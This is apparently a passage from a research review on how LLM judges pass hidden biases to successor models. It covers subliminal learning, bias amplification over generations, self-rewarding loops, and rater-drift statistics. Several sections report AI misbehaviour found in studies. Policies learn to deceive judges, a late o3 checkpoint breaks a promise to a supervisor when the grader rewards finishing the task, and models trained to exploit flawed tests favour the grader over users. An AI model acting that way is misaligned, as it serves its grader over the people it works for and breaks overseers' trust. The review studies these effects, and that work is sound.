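When Sonnet graded the results, the policy trained under Sonnet came last on hard prompts and creative writing and tied for last on legal reasoning. It should have had an advantage if training had strongly taught it Sonnet's preferences. The differences are small, though, and are reported without error margins. Sonnet had also rewarded longer answers during training, so more of this policy's answers ran into the length limit, which may have lowered their scores. The policy evidently did learn Sonnet's preference for longer answers, as Yue and Vance's results would predict.

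The rubrics probably limited the judges' influence, because Zhang and colleagues designed each criterion to state as much of the required content as possible. For example, a criterion might require an answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. The judge only has to check for that explanation, whereas a criterion asking for "a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the judge to decide what counts. Qwen3 235B wrote the rubrics for all three runs, so the experiment varied the judge but not the rubric writer. Any preference in the criteria would have affected all three policies.

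The judges differed in severity. On 100 marks that people checked, Qwen3 235B wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 1, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 18. GRPO cancels some of this difference, and the rubric rewards had no equivalent of the fixed reward for "I don't know" that made severity so harmful in Yue and Vance's runs.

The three policies may have learned different things despite their similar average scores. Llama's missing capitals barely affected its overall results, and the QUBRIC comparison didn't test for losses of that kind. High scores from a judge also don't necessarily mean better answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that policies learned to deceive several judges.

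### Hidden traits in preference labels

The effects so far concern features that a reader could find in the scored answers. A judge might also pass on a trait unrelated to what it is judging. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. That student learned by imitating the teacher's text. Researchers have since studied whether a judge can have the same effect without writing anything the student learns from.

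In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge calculated each continuation's log-probability under a prompt that told it to love a particular animal and under a neutral prompt. The continuation whose log-probability rose most under the animal prompt became the chosen answer, and the one whose log-probability rose least, or fell most, became the rejected answer. They then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

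Suppose one list has a log-probability of −40.0 under the cat-loving prompt and −40.6 under the neutral one, while a second list has −35.0 and −34.9. The second list is far more probable under both prompts, but the procedure ranks the first higher because the cat-loving prompt raises its log-probability by 0.6 and lowers the second's by 0.1. Subtracting the neutral log-probability removes almost everything that would normally affect the judge's score and leaves mainly the effect of the word "cat".

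The researchers compared the student with a control trained on neutral labels and with a student trained on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. After DPO, the student trained on the original labels scored 5.5 points above the control on preference for cats, and the student trained on the swapped labels scored 7.9 points below it. Both students trained on the same lists, so the direction of the labels must account for the difference. In some cases, a second round of judging and training strengthened the shift.

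The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas, and much weaker when the student only imitated the chosen lists. The main experiment also used a subtraction procedure designed to expose the hidden trait, which a normal judge does not do. Still, the experiment shows that labels can carry something that an ordinary test of judge favouritism, such as the one behind the 5.2% leakage score for DPO students, would not detect.

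### Hidden traits in scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's full score could still carry a hidden trait. The students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each student's judge was its starting model, given a preference for one animal by a prompt ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning. The students wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, and the rules barred the animals' names. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list, with no neutral score subtracted. The students trained on these scores for 80 steps of GRPO, in groups of eight lists.

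Any training of this sort can change how often a model names different animals, whatever the judge prefers. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs that started from the same weights and prompts. In one pair, for example, one student's judge loved elephants and the other's loved tigers. For each student, they measured the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 questions about preferences. They defined transfer, $S$, as half the difference between the two students' changes on this measure.

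One group of Qwen pairs shows why the second student is needed. The measure rose by 0.312 under the elephant judge and by 0.263 under the tiger judge. Both students moved towards elephants, so the first student's result alone would have greatly exaggerated the judge's influence. The transfer was half the difference, about 0.024.

#### The covariance behind the effect

A list of numbers can affect an animal preference because the same weights produce both. When GRPO makes one list more likely, it also changes the probabilities of other text slightly, including the names of animals. Let $k(c_i)$ measure how strongly reinforcing list $c_i$ would move the student towards elephants and away from tigers. Let $d(c_i)$ be half the difference between the advantages that the elephant and tiger judges give that list. For the first training step, the transfer is approximately

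$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Since $d$ averages zero within each group, the sum is proportional to a covariance. It is positive when the lists that the elephant judge ranks higher than the tiger judge does are also the ones that move the student towards elephants.

For two lists with $d$ values of 0.1 and −0.1 and $k$ values of 3 and 1, the sum is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. If both lists had a $k$ of 2, the sum would be zero, however much the judges disagreed about them. A judge can therefore have a strong hidden preference that never reaches the student, because it shows up in the wrong lists. The formula describes only the start of training, because the two students later write different lists and the effect of reinforcing a given list changes.

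#### The four stages

Kim and Choi divide the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. Each can fail while the ones before it succeed.

Emission means that the judge's trait appears in its scores. To test for it, the researchers compared disagreement between judges with different animals to disagreement between versions of a judge with the same animal. Judges with different animals disagreed more in 45 of the 46 usable combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair. With invented words, judges favoured letters from their animal's name. With numbers, each animal prompt caused a slight bias towards larger or smaller values. Most of the number bias remained when "You love" was changed to "You hate" in the prompt, so it came mainly from naming the animal, not from fondness for it.

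Absorption is the correlation between $d$ and $k$, which shows whether the judge's hidden preference falls on lists that change this particular student. Transfer is the change that builds up over training, and behaviour is whether that change appears in the student's answers. When averaged over several versions of each judge, absorption predicted the amount of transfer moderately well, with a correlation of 0.49 across 35 combinations.

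Two of the 48 combinations in the full design dropped out because the untrained student seldom wrote valid lists. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which limits the expected share of false positives among them to 5%. One more narrowly missed that threshold. In all 17, the students moved towards the judge's animal, and six of the 17 used only numbers. The remaining combinations had 8 to 28 pairs of students each, too few to rule out small effects.

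Kim and Choi then tested the cause by scoring every list with both judges and rewarding both students with the average. This removed only the part of the reward on which the judges disagreed, a few percent of its variance. In the two combinations tested, the transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before. This is strong evidence that the hidden preference caused the transfer, at least in those two cases.

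The effects were small. A transfer of 0.035 means that the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed between the paired students by a factor of only 1.07. The team also sampled answers in twelve combinations, and the share of direct answers naming the judge's animal changed noticeably in only two. Both changes were smaller than one percentage point, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Training sometimes raised the probability of one form of the name, such as the lowercase form, but not of the capitalised form that the model would normally use to begin an answer.

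#### Judges from other models

When Kim and Choi had the small Qwen model judge the small Llama model and vice versa, they detected no transfer in any combination. They also tried 8B judges from both families on eight combinations that had previously shown transfer, and again detected none. The new judges' animal preferences still showed in their scores, but on different lists. The pattern of those preferences correlated at no more than 0.12 with that of the student's own judge.

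The effect may still exist between different models despite these null results, because it was hard to detect even within one model. But averaged over all 46 usable combinations, it was clearly larger when the judge was the student's own model. An 8B Llama judge did no better with the 1B Llama student, so belonging to the same family wasn't enough. This channel seems most relevant when a policy judges itself or when the judge and policy come from nearly the same checkpoint, as can happen at Moonshot and DeepSeek.

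However, the judges in those pipelines usually mark answers against rubrics, while Kim and Choi's judge returned an exact log-probability. Replacing the eight scores with fixed ranks didn't detectably change the transfer, which suggests that the order of the scores matters more than the distances between them. A rubric with five possible marks would produce many ties and lose some of that order. Nobody has yet shown the effect with written verdicts in reinforcement learning.

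#### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer might want to avoid. One judge was told in its prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi tested twelve combinations, with 40 pairs of students in each.

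At the end of training, six combinations showed clear transfer, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. In one of the latter, students of judges whose trait was a love of rudeness became more inclined than the paired students to describe themselves as polite. The student's response to the scores can determine the direction of the change, so "inheritance" is an imperfect word for the effect.

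The clearest case was harshness in the Qwen students that wrote invented words. The average transfer there was 0.95 times the standard deviation across pairs, so the direction was consistent, but this doesn't mean the behaviour changed much. The team estimated each student's choices from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. In the three combinations where these choices moved with the judge, all in Qwen, they shifted by at most one percentage point. The team asked each student how it would describe its own manner, and didn't test whether it became harsher towards users.

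Measurements of absorption taken before training partly predicted the results. The three combinations with the weakest absorption showed no transfer at any step. The other nine all began to move in the predicted direction, though two of these later reversed. A developer could use this check, but only for a trait it already suspected.

### Preference data that crosses between models

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, obtained much broader transfer with a different kind of data. They used a method called Logit-Linear Selection to search about 740,000 existing preference pairs of ordinary text. For each pair, they measured how strongly a small model, OLMo 2 1B, favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, with and without a prompt telling it to be extremely sycophantic. They kept the 25,000 pairs for which the prompt increased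 this preference most. They selected a second set using a prompt telling the model that it was evil and misaligned.

Each set was used to train five models with DPO: OLMo 2 1B itself, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Rnj-1. The intended trait increased in all five, compared both with the model before training and with the same model trained on randomly selected pairs. The sycophancy test measured how far a model changed its answers to factual questions when the user expressed a belief. For misalignment, another model graded answers to open-ended questions. These tests measure behaviour more directly than a small change in the probability of an animal's name does.

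This seems to conflict with Kim and Choi's failure to detect transfer between families, but differences between the two studies could explain why. Ordinary text contains many cues that different models interpret alike, even if a reader wouldn't connect them with sycophancy, whereas lists of numbers contain few. Kim and Choi's own data show slight signs of this pattern. When the judge and student came from different families, the only part of the judge's preferences that the student shared was for the letters in the animals' names, which carry the same information for both. Hu and colleagues also kept only the 3% or so of available pairs that best matched the prompt, while a judge in reinforcement learning scores everything the policy writes.

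Their result shows that the choice of which preference pairs to train on can carry a trait between models with different ancestry, even when the pairs look unrelated to that trait. A predecessor that filters a successor's preference data could have this effect without scoring any answers during reinforcement learning. The result is not evidence that an ordinary judge would pass sycophancy on to an unrelated model, partly because the original labels, not the selecting model, determined which answer won in each pair.

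### Serving the judge without sharing its taste

A model can also match its judge's preferences without adopting them. Suppose a predecessor prefers answers in bullet points and scores its successor's answers during training. A successor that has inherited this preference will use bullet points under any judge. Another might use them only because it has learned to work out what its judge rewards. The two could behave identically throughout training.

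In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second pattern reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies write code with the quotation marks the grader supposedly rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

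The documents have to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things. In early tests that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model that wrote double quotation marks after learning that the grader liked them might have been trying to please its users. To validate the method, the researchers trained models to serve the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, though the model trained to serve users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four coding tests.

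The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This makes it less likely that the increase came only from later checkpoints being better at learning from the documents.

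In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set claimed that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time.

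Training that rewards cheating can make a model shift further towards its grader's preferences. On a test of one coding habit, the standard gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5 the shifts were 2 and 15 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

Reward-seeking can't easily explain the animal experiments. The judge never scored any mention of elephants, so a student that sought only high scores would have no reason to favour them in later questions. The refusals about former states are harder to classify. Llama may have learned a fixed habit of refusing such questions, or it may have learned that its grader rejected the answers. A fixed habit is the simpler explanation after only 120 steps, but Yue and Vance didn't vary the student's beliefs about its grader.

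The difference would matter when a developer replaces the judge. A reward-seeking successor could drop its predecessor's preferences as soon as it learned what the new judge rewards, without any training on the new scores, whereas an inherited preference would remain until further training changed it. A developer could test which kind of successor it has by using Højmark and colleagues' method to give two copies opposite beliefs about whether their judge shares the predecessor's preferences, then checking whether the copies behave differently.

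## Does inherited bias grow over several generations?

Most experiments so far follow a preference through one round of judging and training, and a few follow it through two. But developers repeat the cycle with every new model. Over many cycles, a bias could fade, level off or grow, depending on how much of it each generation passes on and how much each one adds.

### A simple recursion

Let $b_t$ be the size of a bias in generation $t$, $\lambda$ the share of it that the next generation takes over, and $u$ the new bias that each generation adds in the same direction. Then

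$$b_{t+1} = \lambda b_t + u$$

Nobody has measured $\lambda$ and $u$ for a real series of models, so the values below are only illustrative. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8, $u$ is 1 and the first model has no bias. Its successors have biases of 1, 1.8, 2.44 and so on. The growth slows as the bias approaches 5, the level at which each generation loses a fifth of the bias and adds the same amount back. In general the limit is $u/(1-\lambda)$, so a bias can build up to several times what any one generation adds, even though each model inherits only part of its predecessor's bias. A short experiment would understate the problem, because the bias reaches only 36% of its limit after two generations and 67% after five.

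If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the bias never levels off and reaches 10 after ten generations. If $\lambda$ is 1.1, it reaches about 16, and an existing bias would keep growing even with $u$ at zero. Real biases must eventually stop growing, because an answer can hold only so many bullet points. A $\lambda$ of 1 or more can therefore describe only the generations before a bias reaches its limit.

Fresh human data lowers $\lambda$ because less of the training signal comes from the predecessor. If people without the bias supply a quarter of the signal, and influence is proportional to share, $\lambda$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the limit falls from 5 to 2.5. But people have their own biases, which would add to $u$.

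In the preference leakage experiments, second-generation students kept 82% to 94% of the first generation's average score, which gives a rough idea of $\lambda$ for imitation. That score doesn't measure bias directly, and the experiments cover only one extra generation.

### Traits that models pass on through their own text

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed traits for much longer. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They gave a model one of seven traits, had it write training data for a successor, and repeated the process. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment (for example, advising someone to put an entire bonus into one start-up). GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. The team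 counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the model originally given the trait.

The team used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a chat model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model that had only been pretrained learned from documents its predecessor had written, a small-scale version of pretraining on a web full of model-written text. Each cycle of these two methods normally restarted from the initial model, so only the text could carry the trait forward. The third method was DPO, which the team ran both with restarts and with weights carried over from the previous cycle.

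Imitation mostly preserved or weakened the traits. With enough examples, bliss lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. The luck trait grew in runs with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the team repeated one of the runs in which luck had grown ten times from the same seeded model, with only the random seeds changed, luck never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten such repeats. Of 270 runs with synthetic documents, 12 amplified the trait. When a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent, and one model ended up answering mostly in emoji.

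The results differed with DPO, where the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. When each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights, the luck and bliss traits grew under a wide range of settings. The answers stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

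The earlier formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty, in which training reweights the reference model's probabilities, helps to explain the difference. If the preference data double the odds of a bliss-filled answer over a plain one, five cycles with carried-over weights raise those odds 32-fold, because each cycle's result becomes the next cycle's reference, while five cycles with restarts only double them. The calculation is idealised, because the preference data also change from cycle to cycle, but it shows how a modest effect can accumulate. Real pipelines sometimes carry weights over too, as when Moonshot started Kimi K2.5 from a late K2 checkpoint.

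These runs provide little evidence about judges, because Roe and colleagues fixed the winner of every pair in advance. GPT-4o-mini measured the traits but had no part in the training. A real judge might mark down a model that answers in emoji, or might keep rewarding a habit it shares. Roe and colleagues think the loss of coherence naturally slows the growth of a trait, but this may not apply to subtler biases, since a model can use more and more bullet points and remain coherent. A trait that was only preserved in the imitation runs could also grow under other conditions. The team added each trait only once in those runs, so $u$ was close to zero. A $\lambda$ of 1 then keeps a bias constant, but it produces steady growth if every generation adds more.

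### Biases that the initial model already has

Restarting from the initial model can't remove a bias it already has, and may add that bias again every time. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* using iterated learning, a theory from cognitive science about how language and culture change as each learner learns from the last. In their version, all learners start with the same prior beliefs. Each sees its predecessor's examples, picks the most probable explanation, and produces new examples from it. Ren and colleagues prove that such a chain ends at an explanation that the shared prior favours, unless a filter rules it out.

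An experiment had a language model invent acronyms after seeing the previous round's acronyms in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In one condition, 10 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, and the share of common words rose to 96%. When only uncommon acronyms could pass to the next round, that share ended at 50%.

The theory and the imitation results, which seem to conflict, are compatible if a bias's origin affects whether it grows. Bliss and misanthropy were foreign to the initial models, so each restart tended to weaken them. Each restart would tend to strengthen a preference from pretraining, such as Gemma's for words about relationships, so that kind of bias is more likely to grow. Nobody has compared the two kinds in one experiment. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theory to fine-tuning and argues that passing on more text per generation (50,000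 passages in its case) slows the amplification without stopping it.

In another experiment by Ren and colleagues, Llama 2 7B wrote several answers to each prompt, a different language model judged which were most helpful, and DPO trained Llama on the best and worst. The answers kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping helpfulness high, but a stronger instruction reduced helpfulness. A developer who notices a growing bias can therefore restrain it through the judge. However, each "generation" in this experiment was one update of the same model, and the judge never changed.

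### When each model becomes the next judge

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO on the resulting preference pairs. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round, so the judge changes every round.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a simplified version of self-rewarding training, in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. Success means that the model gives a high probability to its own most likely answer. The bound on the failure rate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per round, and the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

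Putting that reward into the formula for the trained policy shows what the guarantee covers. With $r(y) = \log \pi_t(y)$ and the current model as the reference,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_t(y)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y)/\beta} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, which keeps the answers in the same order. A model that answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 40% would answer "Love" 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The preference, measured as the logarithm of the odds, doubles every round, so $\lambda$ is 2.

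This counts as success in the proof. The effect of the starting model's low confidence fades, but its favourite answer stays the same. The result therefore doesn't support Fu and colleagues' suggestion that it guards against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. They assume that the class of models under study contains the best policy for this self-made reward, and that each prompt has one clear favourite answer. Neither assumption refers to human preferences or any other outside standard, so a bias that the policy and judge share never counts as an error. A model that grades in words might do better, because it can find fault with an answer it was likely to write.

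Two older papers found problems when models repeatedly judged their own output. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini revise their own text for ten rounds based on their own feedback. On a constrained writing task, the models' estimates of their improvement rose much faster than the real improvement. No model was trained, so the experiment shows a judge becoming too generous over a series of prompts but doesn't show that a successor inherits the bias. *CREAM* (2024) found that self-rewarding models, especially small ones of about 7B parameters, label pairs too confidently and accumulate unreliable training data. It gives more weight to preferences that successive versions of the model agree on. That should remove random mistakes, but it won't remove a bias the versions share, because they will agree on that too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about chains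 of model evaluators, which can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment.

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the policy grades itself against many task-specific criteria to limit exploitation. One judge's bias can still affect every score, as with Moonshot's alternative rubrics.

### How much outside data a loop needs

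Mathematical studies of "self-consuming" models, which train on their own or one another's output, predict that enough outside data stops the runaway growth. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who select a model's outputs for its next round of training and whose tastes drift towards what the model produces. A judge that developers rebuild from each new model would be in a similar position to those users. Without outside data, any output with a large enough initial advantage takes over. In a test with an image generator, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats led to cats taking over instead. When real images made up 90% of each training set, the mix stayed nearly even in both cases.

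The theory guarantees this stability only if outside data makes up more than five sixths of the training set, even when users barely distinguish between outputs. At the selectivity used in the image test, the theory's formula would allow only about one synthetic example in ten billion. The test was stable with one in ten, so the formula is far too conservative for a developer to use in deciding how much human data to buy.

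*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extended the analysis to two models that train on each other's output. If the share of real data in both training sets exceeds a threshold, the pair converges to a single stable state wherever it starts. The theory doesn't cover pairs below the threshold, so they may or may not diverge. Models that converge stop changing but can still be biased. Their final alignment can differ from that of models trained only on real data, by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

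More human selection can make results worse. In one experiment, two rules stood in for people's preferences, one favouring warm colours for the first image model and the other favouring cool colours for the second. Adding warm images selected by the rule raised the first model's score when that model took little data from the second, but lowered it when it took more. The paper's numerical example of this reversal is less convincing, because the two models would never settle at the state it analyses. With the example's values, one component of any deviation from that state grows by a factor of 1.64 and changes sign each time round the loop.

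Even new, accurate labels may fail to correct a judge if they cover only the policy's current outputs. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated a policy and a small reward model, and repeatedly retrained the reward model on correct scores for the policy's recent outputs. The policy first approached the best output, then drifted away as it exploited the reward model's errors. The drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true scores.

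The proposed remedy trains the policy to account for its own effect on the reward model's next update. In a test with Llama 3.2 1B, the corrected policies won 63% of decided comparisons against ordinarily trained ones when the correction could use the labels directly, and 55% when it had to estimate them. However, a frozen language model supplied those labels, so the standard was fixed and did not come from people.

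### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a chain of models in which each judges the next, with human reference scores in every generation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judging with a previous-generation model as a natural way for AI development to proceed. It uses a weaker model to judge a stronger one and withholds the correct answers to measure exploitation, but it tests only one generation.

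A fuller experiment would start with a judge whose bias researchers have measured on a set of human-rated answers. That judge would train a policy, which would then serve as the judge for training the next policy, and each new judge would score the same set of answers. People would also need to rate new answers from every generation, since a bias might appear only in text that the early models never wrote. Some chains could train every generation from the same base model, while others could continue from the previous generation's weights. A control chain could keep the original judge throughout.

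Running two chains that differ only in the first judge's bias would separate inherited bias from new bias. Suppose the first judges have biases of 4 and 2, and their successors have biases of 4.2 and 2.6. The gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.6, so $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the new bias $u$ is 1 in each chain. The first chain alone would show only a rise from 4 to 4.2, which could also come from a $\lambda$ of 1.05 and no new bias. The bias would level off at 5 if $\lambda$ were 0.8 and $u$ were 1, but it would keep growing if $\lambda$ were 1.05.

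## How testing organisations detect and correct drift in human raters

To follow a bias through several generations of judges, we have to compare judges that scored different answers at different times. Testing organisations face the same problem with human raters. The candidates change every year, as do many of the raters, and returning raters may have become harsher or more lenient. If average marks fall, the organisation has to find out whether the essays got worse or the marking got stricter.

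### Common rating errors

Suppose several raters mark history essays from 0 to 5. A rater who gives 2 to essays that most colleagues would give 3 is severe. A rater who gives nearly every essay a 2 or a 3 shows central tendency. Halo occurs when a rater admires a candidate's prose and therefore gives high marks for use of evidence, which the rubric treats separately. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) adds a category for raters who are harsh only in certain circumstances, such as on one topic or with one group of candidates. This conditional harshness corresponds to the term $b\,f(y)$ in the earlier formula for a judge's score.

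Any of these tendencies can change over time. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished between a rater's gradual departure from agreed standards during one session and differences between sessions. By comparing raters with each other, a supervisor may notice that one is getting stricter during the week, but would miss a change that affected everyone. If all the raters now give 2 to essays that would have earned 3 last year, they still agree with each other. Eckes therefore separates checks against other raters from checks against an outside standard, usually scores that a group of experts has agreed on.

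### The many-facet Rasch model

The most widely used statistical model of rater severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It gives the odds that an answer receives score $k$ instead of the score just below it:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the candidate's ability, $\delta$ the difficulty of the question and $\alpha$ the rater's severity. The threshold $\tau_k$ reflects how hard it is to get from score $k-1$ to score $k$. All four are measured in logits, and a change of one logit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

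This version assumes that a rater's severity stays the same. To allow for drift, researchers add a term $\gamma_{jt}$ for how much harsher than usual rater $j$ is in period $t$:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - (\alpha_j + \gamma_{jt}) - \tau_k$$

Take an essay marked from 0 to 3, by a candidate with an ability of 1, on a question with a difficulty of 0. The rater's usual severity is 0, and the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. On Monday $\gamma$ is 0, so the log odds are 2 for a score of 1 over 0, 1 for 2 over 1, and 0 for 3 over 2. By Friday the rater has become half a logit harsher, which lowers each of these by 0.5. Since the probabilities of the four scores must add up to 1, the log odds determine all of them:

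| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.1% | 15.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 2.22 |
| Friday | 5.8% | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 1.88 |

The same essay loses a third of a point on average, and its chance of the top score falls from 41% to 26%.

In practice, analysts start from the scores and estimate the abilities and severities that best explain them. A candidate who got a 2 from a harsh rater then receives a higher ability estimate than one who got a 2 from a lenient rater. In *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, Engelhard and Myford (2003) analysed the 1999 round of an examination that American high-school students take for college credit. Adjusting for severity would have changed the grades of about 30% of the students, nearly all by no more than one grade.

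### Why raters need to mark some of the same work

The Rasch formula depends only on differences, so if every candidate's ability and every rater's severity rose by 1, all the probabilities would stay the same. The scores alone therefore can't show whether this year's candidates are weaker than last year's or this year's raters are harsher. Distinguishing the two requires something that connects the years, and comparing two raters within a year likewise requires something that connects them.

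Suppose rater A gives essays from one school an average score of 3.4, and rater B gives essays from another school an average of 2.9. The gap could come from the raters or from the essays. Suppose both also mark the same 20 essays, and A's scores average 3.1 and B's average 3.0. A is only 0.1 more lenient on the same work, so most of the original gap probably comes from the essays.

Random assignment also helps because it gives raters comparable sets of essays. If the sets are large, a difference between two raters' average scores is mostly a difference in severity. But random assignment within each year can't make one year's candidates comparable with the next year's.

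Many programmes have two people score each answer independently and bring in a third when their scores differ by more than a set amount. This reduces the effect of one rater's mistakes and also gives raters answers in common. The most thorough arrangement would have every rater score every answer, but few programmes could afford it. In a balanced design, every pair of raters has the same number of answers in common. Ten raters form 45 pairs, so with 1,080 answers each pair would score 24 and each rater 216.

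*Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) also describes a simpler arrangement, in which ten raters form a ring and each shares essays with only two others. Raters on opposite sides of the ring have no essays in common, but a chain of shared essays still connects them. In earlier research that Park reviews, designs of this kind gave good estimates of the raters' characteristics, though the estimates were less accurate for raters who marked few essays.

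Some programmes double-score only a sample of answers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US survey of what school pupils know, run by the federal agency NCES. In its writing assessment, a second person scores 25% of the answers to questions with few responses and 5% for questions with many, according to NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement*. Supervisors use the results to monitor individual scorers.

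Each essay in the Advanced Placement English examination received only one rating, so no two raters scored the same essay. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, created overlap by asking a panel of highly experienced raters to agree on scores for a set of benchmark essays, then giving copies to the other raters during normal marking. The benchmarks were an anchor set that connected the raters to one another. They also supplied a standard from outside the group, which double scoring by ordinary raters doesn't do.

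### How much raters drift

Raters' severity can change within days. In a 2000 study by Congdon and McQueen, which Park reviews, 16 raters marked the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. The raters differed significantly from one another in severity, and individual raters' severity also changed from one day to the next.

Some drift has a consistent direction. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports that the judges of a television dance competition gave increasingly high scores over 20 seasons, and that professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. In an experiment, people also rated short stories more favourably as a two-week sequence went on. The stories came in random order, so the rise can't be explained by improving quality, as it might be for the dancers and students.

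Other changes are harder to detect because they barely alter the average score. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested Rasch methods on simulated ratings, so they knew which raters had drifted. The methods were useful for finding raters whose severity changed or who began to use the ends of the scale more or less often, especially when the changes were moderate or large. They were much worse at detecting practice and fatigue effects, in which a rater becomes more or less accurate. The chance of detecting these exceeded 50% only when the effect was very large. False alarms occurred about as often as the tests were designed to allow. Real marking may be harder to analyse, because raters can drift in several ways at once and each simulation contained only one pattern of drift.

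Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, used Rasch methods to analyse ratings from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature examination. They found that some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed, and that others changed how they used the scale's categories.

The evidence that telling raters about their drift corrects it is weak. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods while they marked an essay for the Golden State Examination in California. The team gave the estimates to table leaders, who explained them to the raters. The raters drifted towards the average, but they might have done so without feedback. A planned comparison with raters who received none failed, probably because information leaked between the groups through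 the table leaders.

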